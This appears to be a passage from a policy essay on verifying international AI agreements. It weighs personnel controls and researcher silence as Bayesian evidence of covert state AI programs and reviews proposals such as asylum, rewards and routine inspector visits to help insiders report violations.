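Flyorov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, he wrote to Stalin. Linda Hall Library says that Stalin promptly set up a bomb program, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Moscow also had better evidence, because Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The case shows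 that an outsider can make this kind of inference correctly, but not that a government would act on it alone.

Flyorov's inference also had limits. He believed that Germany and the Western Allies were both building a bomb, but Soviet scientists who went to Germany in 1945 found that its nuclear project had not got very far. The absence of published papers had not distinguished a small project from a gigantic one. His success is also famous because he was right, while people who wrongly draw similar conclusions from missing papers are mostly forgotten.

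A lack of published papers would be weaker evidence of a secret program in AI, because companies also withhold their methods for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for instance, left out the model's size and training method, partly because of competition.

### How much one control should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio gives the size of the change. As in the earlier examples, the numbers are invented and an outside government initially thinks that 100 of every 1,000 laboratories hide a covert program.

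Suppose a strict travel limit is 90% likely at a laboratory with a covert program and 60% likely at one without, a ratio of 1.5. Among the 1,000 laboratories, 90 violators and 540 honest laboratories would have the limit. If the government learns that a particular laboratory has one, its estimate of the chance that the laboratory is a violator should rise from 10% to 90 in 630, or about 14%.

A rarer sign can be much stronger evidence. If 30% of violators show it but only 3% of honest laboratories do, violators are 10 times as likely to show it. Among 100 violators and 900 honest laboratories, 30 violators and 27 honest laboratories would then show the sign, and the estimated chance that a laboratory showing it is a violator rises to about 53%.

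| | Travel limit | Rarer sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with a covert program | 90% | 30% |
| Chance without one | 60% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Estimate if outsiders see it | 14% | 53% |
| Estimate if they know it is absent | 2.7% | 7.4% |

The last row shows that a common control can be more informative when it is missing. Nearly all the violators in the example limit travel, so a laboratory that lets its staff travel freely is probably honest. The rarer sign is more informative when it is present. Most violators do not show it, so its absence is only mildly reassuring.

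A common control can also provide only limited evidence of a violation. Even if every violator limited travel, the 540 honest laboratories with the same limit would keep the estimated probability of a violation at or below 15.6%. All six of the exposed programs in the previous section used personnel controls, so the chance of seeing the usual ones at a covert program is probably high. The estimate therefore depends most on how common these controls are elsewhere, which outsiders can at least try to measure at laboratories that operate openly.

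### Putting the controls and the silence together

A government that sees a travel limit may also know that no insider has come forward. In the earlier silence example, a covert program had an 86% chance of going three years without an insider coming forward if it used personnel controls, and a 22% chance if it didn't. This table combines those figures with the travel limit, which it treats as a sign that all the controls are in place.

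| Out of 1,000 laboratories | Controls visible | No controls visible |
|---|---|---|
| Have a covert program | 90 | 10 |
| Have one and stay silent for three years | 77 | 2.2 |
| Are honest, and so silent | 540 | 360 |
| Estimate after three silent years | 12.5% | 0.6% |

If the outside government sees controls and no informant comes forward for three years, its estimate of the chance of a violation ends slightly above the initial 10%, because the controls raised it more than the silence lowered it. If the government sees no controls over the same period and no informant comes forward, it can be nearly certain that the laboratory is honest, because a violator would probably have imposed travel limits and would probably have had an informant by then.

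The calculation multiplies the ratio for the controls by the ratio for silence. It assumes that once we know whether a program exists and whether it has controls, nothing else connects the controls with the silence. A state that limits travel may also keep its team small and choose unusually loyal people, which would raise the probability of silence above 86%. If silence were certain, the estimate with visible controls would stay at 14%.

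The 0.6% estimate is more fragile because it depends on the assumption that a laboratory without visible controls has none. If its controls were hidden, 8.6 of the 10 violators in that column would stay silent instead of 2.2, and the estimate would be 2.3%.

Independence matters even more when outsiders see several controls at once. Three unrelated signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate from 10% to 27%. But passport custody, travel approval and limits on relatives often come from the same official decision. If one implies the others, seeing all three is no more evidence than seeing one, and the estimate should rise only to 14%.

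### Passports, lists and families

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate these ratios for real controls, so any ranking of them is a judgment.

Holding employees' passports is weak evidence of a covert program at a Chinese state body because, as The Straits Times noted, the practice is common there for senior executives. If 90% of state bodies without a covert program and 95% of those with one held passports, discovering the practice would raise a 10% estimate that a body had such a program only to 10.5%. The practice is more unusual at a private company such as DeepSeek, but competitors' interest in its methods would explain it without any covert program.

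Officials choose people for China's travel-approval list by their importance, so outsiders learn almost nothing new when a well-known model developer is on it. They would learn more if the list included people whose declared work did not seem to justify their inclusion. If 30 of the freight laboratory's 500 employees needed approval to travel, and all 30 had job titles such as "route planner", a verifier would have good reason to ask what they really did.

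Limits on spouses and children appear to be newer and rarer, but they are strong evidence of a covert program only if covert programs use them much more often than honest ones. A government that fears losing a star researcher to a foreign company has the same reason to keep the family at home as a government hiding a violation. If 10% of covert programs and 5% of honest laboratories had such limits, seeing them would raise the estimated probability of a covert program from about 10% to 18%.

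### Researchers who stop publishing

Names vanishing from papers and conference programs could be more useful, though a verifier would have to look for groups of missing names. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyzes scientific literature to monitor nuclear programs, and suggests doing the same for AI. He expects this to work mainly against people who break the rules openly. Looking for researchers who have stopped publishing, as Flyorov did, would extend the method to people who hide their work.

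Treating each researcher who stops publishing as a warning sign would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a verifier follows 10,000 researchers, and 8% stop publishing each year because they have changed jobs, retired or joined a company that keeps its methods private. A covert program then recruits 40 of the others. Of the 840 people who stop publishing that year, fewer than 5% have joined the program.

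When several researchers at one institute stop publishing in the same year, it is harder to dismiss as coincidence than when one does. If each person decided independently and stopped at the usual 8% rate, 12 of an institute's 30 publishing researchers would stop in the same year less than once in 600,000 cases. But people in a group often stop for a shared and innocent reason, such as a new publication policy or a startup that hires the whole team, so the verifier would have to check for those reasons first. The evidence would be stronger if the missing researchers had all specialized in something the agreement forbids and nobody could say where they now worked.

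### Hiring people to catch insiders

AI companies have recently begun hiring counterintelligence specialists, whose work includes catching employees who steal secrets or spy. In November 2026, Reuters reported counts of these positions from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
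| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

Reports of Revelio's counts differ on the year of Anthropic's figure of 9. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) gives 2023 in its summary but 2024 in the main text. CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence?* and the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) both give 2024, which is almost certainly right. It is also unclear whether Revelio counted hires or job advertisements, and the totals could differ because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. CzechCrunch writes of people hired, while The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, which carries the Reuters report without these counts, refers to roles "being posted".

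Growth this fast is a contrast in the military sense, but the companies have an obvious ordinary reason for it. They fear espionage, theft and blackmail, and OpenAI had just found a recorder in a meeting room. The figures are also not adjusted for company growth. Constantin describes vetting, insider-risk monitoring and closed buildings at companies whose AI work is publicly known, so such measures do little to show whether a company is hiding a program or protecting valuable work.

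ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines used to print advanced chips, has set up an intelligence center and advertised for an officer in Taiwan to look for spies and saboteurs among insiders. ASML does not develop frontier AI models, yet it hires such people for the same reasons as OpenAI. A company with something worth stealing is likely to want them whatever it is working on.

Job advertisements reveal more about commercial plans than about covert programs. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson note that an advertisement for a camera software engineer suggests a device with a camera. A separate study examined about 1,080 postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its researchers, Pierguido Iezzi, said that other developers publish their vacancies too differently to be compared as rigorously, according to Help Net Security's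 *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* (2026). A covert program can avoid this kind of analysis even more simply, by recruiting without advertising.

Most of these signs show only that an employer or a state considers the work valuable. Controls that are too strict for the declared work, or specialists who disappear with no plausible new employer, may be better evidence of a covert program. A sudden change with no spy case, takeover or new law to explain it would also deserve attention.

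### How a state could hide the signs

A state that knows outsiders are watching for personnel controls could avoid using them, but this would be risky. In the example, a covert program without controls has a 78% chance of producing at least one convincing report within three years, compared with 14% for a program with them. Going without controls would keep outsiders' estimate from rising from 10% to 14%, which is too small a benefit to justify the added risk.

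The state would do better to keep the controls and make them less visible. It could recruit people with no relatives abroad and no wish to travel, so that it never has to refuse them a trip. Managers could give advice in person instead of issuing rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend keeping normal leave policies as long as possible before an operation and avoiding drastic changes in procedure. Similarly, a laboratory could tighten its travel rules over several years, until foreign analysts regarded them as normal.

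If covert programs became good at hiding their controls, a visible control could be a sign of honesty. Suppose only 30% of covert programs had a visible travel limit, compared with 60% of honest laboratories. Seeing a limit would then lower the estimated chance that a laboratory was covert from 10% to about 5%, and seeing none would raise it to 16%. An outside government that did not know how far the other state had adapted could not tell whether seeing a limit should raise or lower its estimate.

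Another approach is to impose the same controls on the whole sector. If every AI laboratory in the country limits travel, the limit no longer distinguishes one from another, and its ratio falls to 1. Three years of silence would then leave the estimate for each at 8.7%, lower than the 12.5% for a laboratory that stands out. But an honest laboratory could no longer bring its own estimate down to 0.6% by letting its staff travel freely.

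A state can get some of this benefit without covering everyone. Extending the rarer sign from 3% of honest laboratories to 15% would cut the ratio from 10 to 2 and the estimate from 53% to 18%. It would also place new restrictions on 108 of the 900 honest laboratories, causing resentment and recruitment problems. American doctrine includes a related technique, in which forces create many false indicators to make the real ones hard for foreign analysts to interpret.

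Sector-wide controls do not prove that a state is hiding anything. A government might impose them on every laboratory just to prevent technology theft, and any covert program would benefit by accident. China's approval system, as Bloomberg described it, is not sector-wide, because officials choose the individuals it covers.

Publications are easier to fake than travel. A covert team could keep submitting minor papers on permitted subjects and send someone to the usual conferences. If the Allies had continued publishing a few harmless fission papers in 1941, Flyorov might have noticed nothing unusual.

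### Sensitive work is not necessarily forbidden

A state can have good reasons to protect work that breaks no agreement. The freight laboratory might have an army contract to plan supply convoys. The software would be a narrow tool of the kind the agreement allows, but an enemy would want to know the routes. The army would therefore insist on vetting the engineers, limiting their travel and keeping their papers out of journals. An outside analyst would see nearly all the same signs that a covert agent program would produce.

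This objection also changes the estimates. Suppose the 3% figure for the rarer sign came from ordinary commercial laboratories, but 100 of the 900 honest laboratories do secret, permitted work. If these show the sign as often as violators do, 54 honest laboratories will have it, alongside 30 violators. The probability that a laboratory with the sign is a violator then falls from 53% to 36%. If 300 honest laboratories do such work, it falls to 22%. The sign is still good evidence of secrecy in both cases, but it becomes less useful for judging whether the secret work breaks the agreement as more honest laboratories do secret work.

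A government should therefore be slow to make accusations. If it accused every laboratory with a travel limit in the original example, it would be wrong six times out of seven. Customers and foreign partners might abandon an innocent laboratory. Its own state might look for whoever had talked to foreigners and punish employees who had said nothing. Other honest laboratories might relax their security to avoid suspicion, which would make AI systems easier to steal. If security alone attracted accusations, governments would also have less reason to join or stay in an agreement.

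Iraq, which had deceived inspectors for years but turned out to have no stockpiles in 2003, is a warning against reading secrecy as proof.

A government that started out 10% sure and wanted to be 90% sure before making an accusation would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81. No personnel control discussed here is likely to come close to that on its own. The rarer sign and an informant's report might reach it together, if the report was not based on the same sign.

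Controls can be useful at much lower confidence if they only help a verifier decide where to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher suggests that warrants under an AI agreement could follow this precedent, although no state has yet requested such an inspection. In the original example, inspecting the 57 laboratories with the rarer sign would cover 30 of the 100 violators, while 57 random inspections would cover about six. The other 70 violators would not show the sign, so the verifier would still need random inspections or informants to find them.

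## Ways to keep a route open for informants

Visible controls would lead inspectors to only some covert programs, so an agreement would still depend on people willing to talk. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how to help them, even if a state vets and monitors them and limits their travel.

Baker and colleagues include informants in a verification system with six layers. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Governments could start the human layers quickly, while the technical ones still need a lot of research. Human sources would also help protect the technical layers, because the people who tamper with a chip or sensor could report it.

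The table lists six ways to help informants. None would undo the effects of screening, because a laboratory chooses its staff before inspectors meet them.

| Proposal | What it would weaken | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum that includes family | Fear of reprisals after leaving | Rules that stop the family from leaving |
| Financial rewards | Fear of losing a career | Monitoring, travel limits and the threat of prison |
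| Anonymous channels | Fear of being identified | Monitoring of the informant's own devices |
| Routine visits to inspectors | Monitoring of outside contacts | The state's influence over who attends |
| Interviews on neutral ground | Eavesdropping, and travel limits for that trip | Questioning on return, and relatives at home |
| A right to travel | Passport custody and travel approval | Limits on anyone the state leaves off the list |

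### Asylum for the whole family

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require governments to offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents, and coordinate their transit. It would also protect close associates who helped an informant make a report or are at risk because of it.

A foreign visa would help most if the family is already together abroad. If an engineer is at a conference in Singapore and the children are in Beijing, a visa will not get the children through the airport. The draft tries to solve this by forbidding the home state to retaliate, including through "restriction of movement", and by counting mistreatment of an informant as a violation of the agreement. But a state with a covert program is already violating the agreement, so the prospect of a second violation may not deter it.

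Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, may also need an amendment or a supplement to make clear that AI informants qualify. They cite two American laws as precedents. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year, along with their immediate families, for intelligence or national security reasons, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. A government that suspects asylum is a cover for espionage could point to the 1949 law.

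### Reporting without being noticed

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance and rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. Encryption alone cannot protect a channel from such surveillance, so Baker and colleagues propose in-person meetings.

Under one plan, a laboratory must regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that inspectors have secured. Every visit lasts the same length of time, so an engineer who reports a violation is away no longer than a colleague who has nothing to report. Some companies that supply AI developers have around 100,000 employees, so only those in the most relevant jobs would go.

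Employees might not know what their laboratory has told the inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read the relevant parts of its statements on a computer in a secured room. Representatives of the laboratory and the inspectors supervise, but neither can see the screen. An engineer at the freight laboratory might read that all its chips are used to plan truck routes, and could then tell the inspectors that this is false.

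In the earlier example with all personnel controls in place, an insider's attempt to report had a 20% chance of getting through. If visits raised this to 80% and changed nothing else, the chance of three years without a convincing report would fall from 86% to 55%. If asylum also doubled insiders' willingness to report, the chance of three years without a convincing report would fall to 30%.

These figures assume that all 500 insiders attend. If the laboratory sent only 100, visits alone would lower the chance of silence to just 79%. Inspectors could look for missing people by checking publications and social media, and by comparing each team's size with what its work normally requires. They could also test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require, in case the laboratory sent impostors. Each impostor would also know about the deception and could report it.

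Anonymity is harder to protect after the report arrives. The draft agreement requires its technical body to keep informants' identities secret, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese laboratory, the report could reach Beijing. Even without a name, a detail that only six people knew could expose the engineer. The agreement would need to let the technical body withhold reports from the government accused in them.

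The draft also requires its Executive Council to reach consensus before a short-notice inspection, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other government would still have the informant's report, but a blocked inspection might discourage other informants.

### Interviews on neutral ground

The proposals disagree about who should be present when researchers are interviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and Scher repeats the idea in his 2026 catalog of 28 verification mechanisms. Oversight could stop a foreign interviewer from pressing for trade secrets or offering a bribe,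 but it would also stop most people from accusing their own government.

The United Nations tried a stronger rule in Iraq. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, inside or outside the country, and to help them and their families travel. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that his team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring office. Inspectors later held some private interviews but took nobody abroad before the invasion that March.

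Many governments wrongly took the scientists' refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but the scientists may have feared their government whether or not they had anything to reveal. Routine visits avoid part of this problem because nobody has to choose to attend, so an informant behaves the same way as an employee with nothing to report.

### What moves people to report

Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers' motives to help governments design an AI whistleblower office. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by an American advocacy group and the other by Wikipedia. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. They compared several points of view to avoid taking whistleblowers' own accounts at face value.

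| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Received death threats | At least 13% |

The high share of informants with a moral motive suggests that potential informants need to know they are taking part in something wrong. Managers of a covert program can tell staff that the work is legal or defensive, as Biopreparat's managers did. Scher proposes teaching researchers at high-risk organizations what the agreement forbids and how to report violations. This training would cost little and make such a cover story harder to maintain.

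The low share who sought anonymity is less informative, because famous whistleblowers are usually those whose names became public. All four who sought anonymity had it at first, but investigators later identified two of them.

These findings may not apply to a closed state program. Most of the whistleblowers could turn to newspapers, courts or elected representatives. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, so some whistleblowers did face prison. But the most common forms of retaliation were harassment and dismissal, which are much milder than what a security service can do to an informant and their relatives.

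### Paying informants

Beri and Baker recommend rewards, partly because money mattered in 27% of their cases, even though only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information. Scher puts the SEC's total payments to informants at more than $2 billion since 2010.

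An agreement between states would need to fund rewards for informants with something other than fines, because a government running a covert program is unlikely to pay one. Member states could contribute to a common fund. An engineer inside a closed program might still have no safe way to collect the reward or explain the sudden wealth.

Scher and colleagues leave rewards for informants out of their draft text. They say states could add rewards, but warn that others might see this as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

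Rewards could also attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if investigators reject them. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid 47 people. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for claims that someone else can confirm.

We can estimate how much the checking matters. In the earlier example with personnel controls and some false reports, a convincing report raised the outside estimate from 10% to 20%. If rewards doubled insiders' willingness to report and investigators kept the chance of a false report the same, a report would raise the estimate to 27%. If the chance of a false report also doubled, a report would raise the estimate to only 18%, less than it would without rewards.

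### A right to travel

The draft agreement's ban on restricting informants' movement is the closest these proposals come to a right to travel. The ban concerns retaliation, so it would not clearly prohibit a state from taking everyone's passport before anyone had informed.

General human rights law is not much help either. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but lets states restrict this right by law to protect national security. The United States has ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

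An AI agreement could be more specific by having each state list its AI researchers and promise that any of them could spend two weeks abroad each year with their families. Refusing to let a researcher travel would then be a violation that other governments could count, rather than an ambiguous sign of secrecy.

States would want the right to refuse foreign travel to people they suspect of theft, and a covert program could use that exception to keep its staff at home. If a country had 2,500 listed researchers and could refuse travel to 2% of them, it could hold back a secret team of 50. It could also leave that team off the list. Governments that fear losing talent would also object, since every trip would give foreign employers a chance to recruit their researchers. Routine visits near the laboratory would probably be easier to negotiate because staff would not have to leave the country.

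### What the law protects today

Employees of AI companies in the United States have some legal protection, mostly for reports to American authorities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power over the matter. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The rules cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer who trains agents might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

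A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to certain dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it without a full debate, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November and seem eager to act on technology, but their plans for AI are unclear, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

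*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes what employees have faced without a law protecting AI whistleblowers. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. An international agreement could narrow this gap if countries wrote its bans into their own laws.

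None of these American protections covers a person held inside another country's secret program. A California court cannot make that country return an engineer's passport or stop its police from questioning the engineer's family. SB 53 also would not protect an American who revealed a classified US program to a foreign government.

### Separating security from interference

Governments will say that some of these schemes amount to recruiting spies. Baker and colleagues reply that both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what inspectors may ask. Scher adds that national leaders could publicly declare that secret AI work is a serious offense, even when done under orders, and encourage people to report it. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Even if a government made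 such a declaration insincerely, an engineer could use it to argue that reporting was loyal.

The suspicion would have some basis. Routine visits would give inspectors the names of a country's most important AI staff and time alone with each of them. If the inspectors worked for a rival government, its intelligence service could use those meetings to choose whom to recruit. Inspectors from an independent body would be easier to accept, but the draft agreement has the United States and China conduct the interviews themselves.

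The other serious objection is that employees could use a route for informants to steal secrets. Baker and colleagues would let an employee describe a violation and suggest what to inspect, but not hand over copies of models, data or code outside a secure system. Laboratories could therefore keep searching bags, blocking downloads and restricting access to model weights. These measures would not stop an engineer from explaining a valuable idea aloud. Agreeing in advance on what inspectors may ask would help, because the laboratory could check with its staff afterward whether inspectors had asked anything else. But managers could use those conversations to look for informants, so the agreement would need to limit them too.

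Some verification measures would increase surveillance. Scher's catalog includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, overseen by inspectors, and secured workplaces without personal phones. Inspectors could use the software to check for forbidden research, but the employer might also learn who had been looking for evidence if it could read the software's records.

Past arms control shows how hard it is to permit secrecy except where it hides a violation. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally took effect, let the United States and the Soviet Union encrypt radio data from missile tests unless doing so impeded verification. Washington later accused Moscow of breaking the rule, and the two disagreed about how much data was needed for verification. The START treaty of 1991 left much less room for dispute because it banned nearly all such encryption.

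A rule against personnel controls "intended to hide violations" would probably cause disputes about intent, since nearly every control also has an ordinary security purpose. Inspectors could more easily enforce a fixed duty, such as two private visits a year for every listed employee. A laboratory could then vet and monitor its staff at work as strictly as it liked, as long as it did not prevent the visits or punish anyone for what they said during them.
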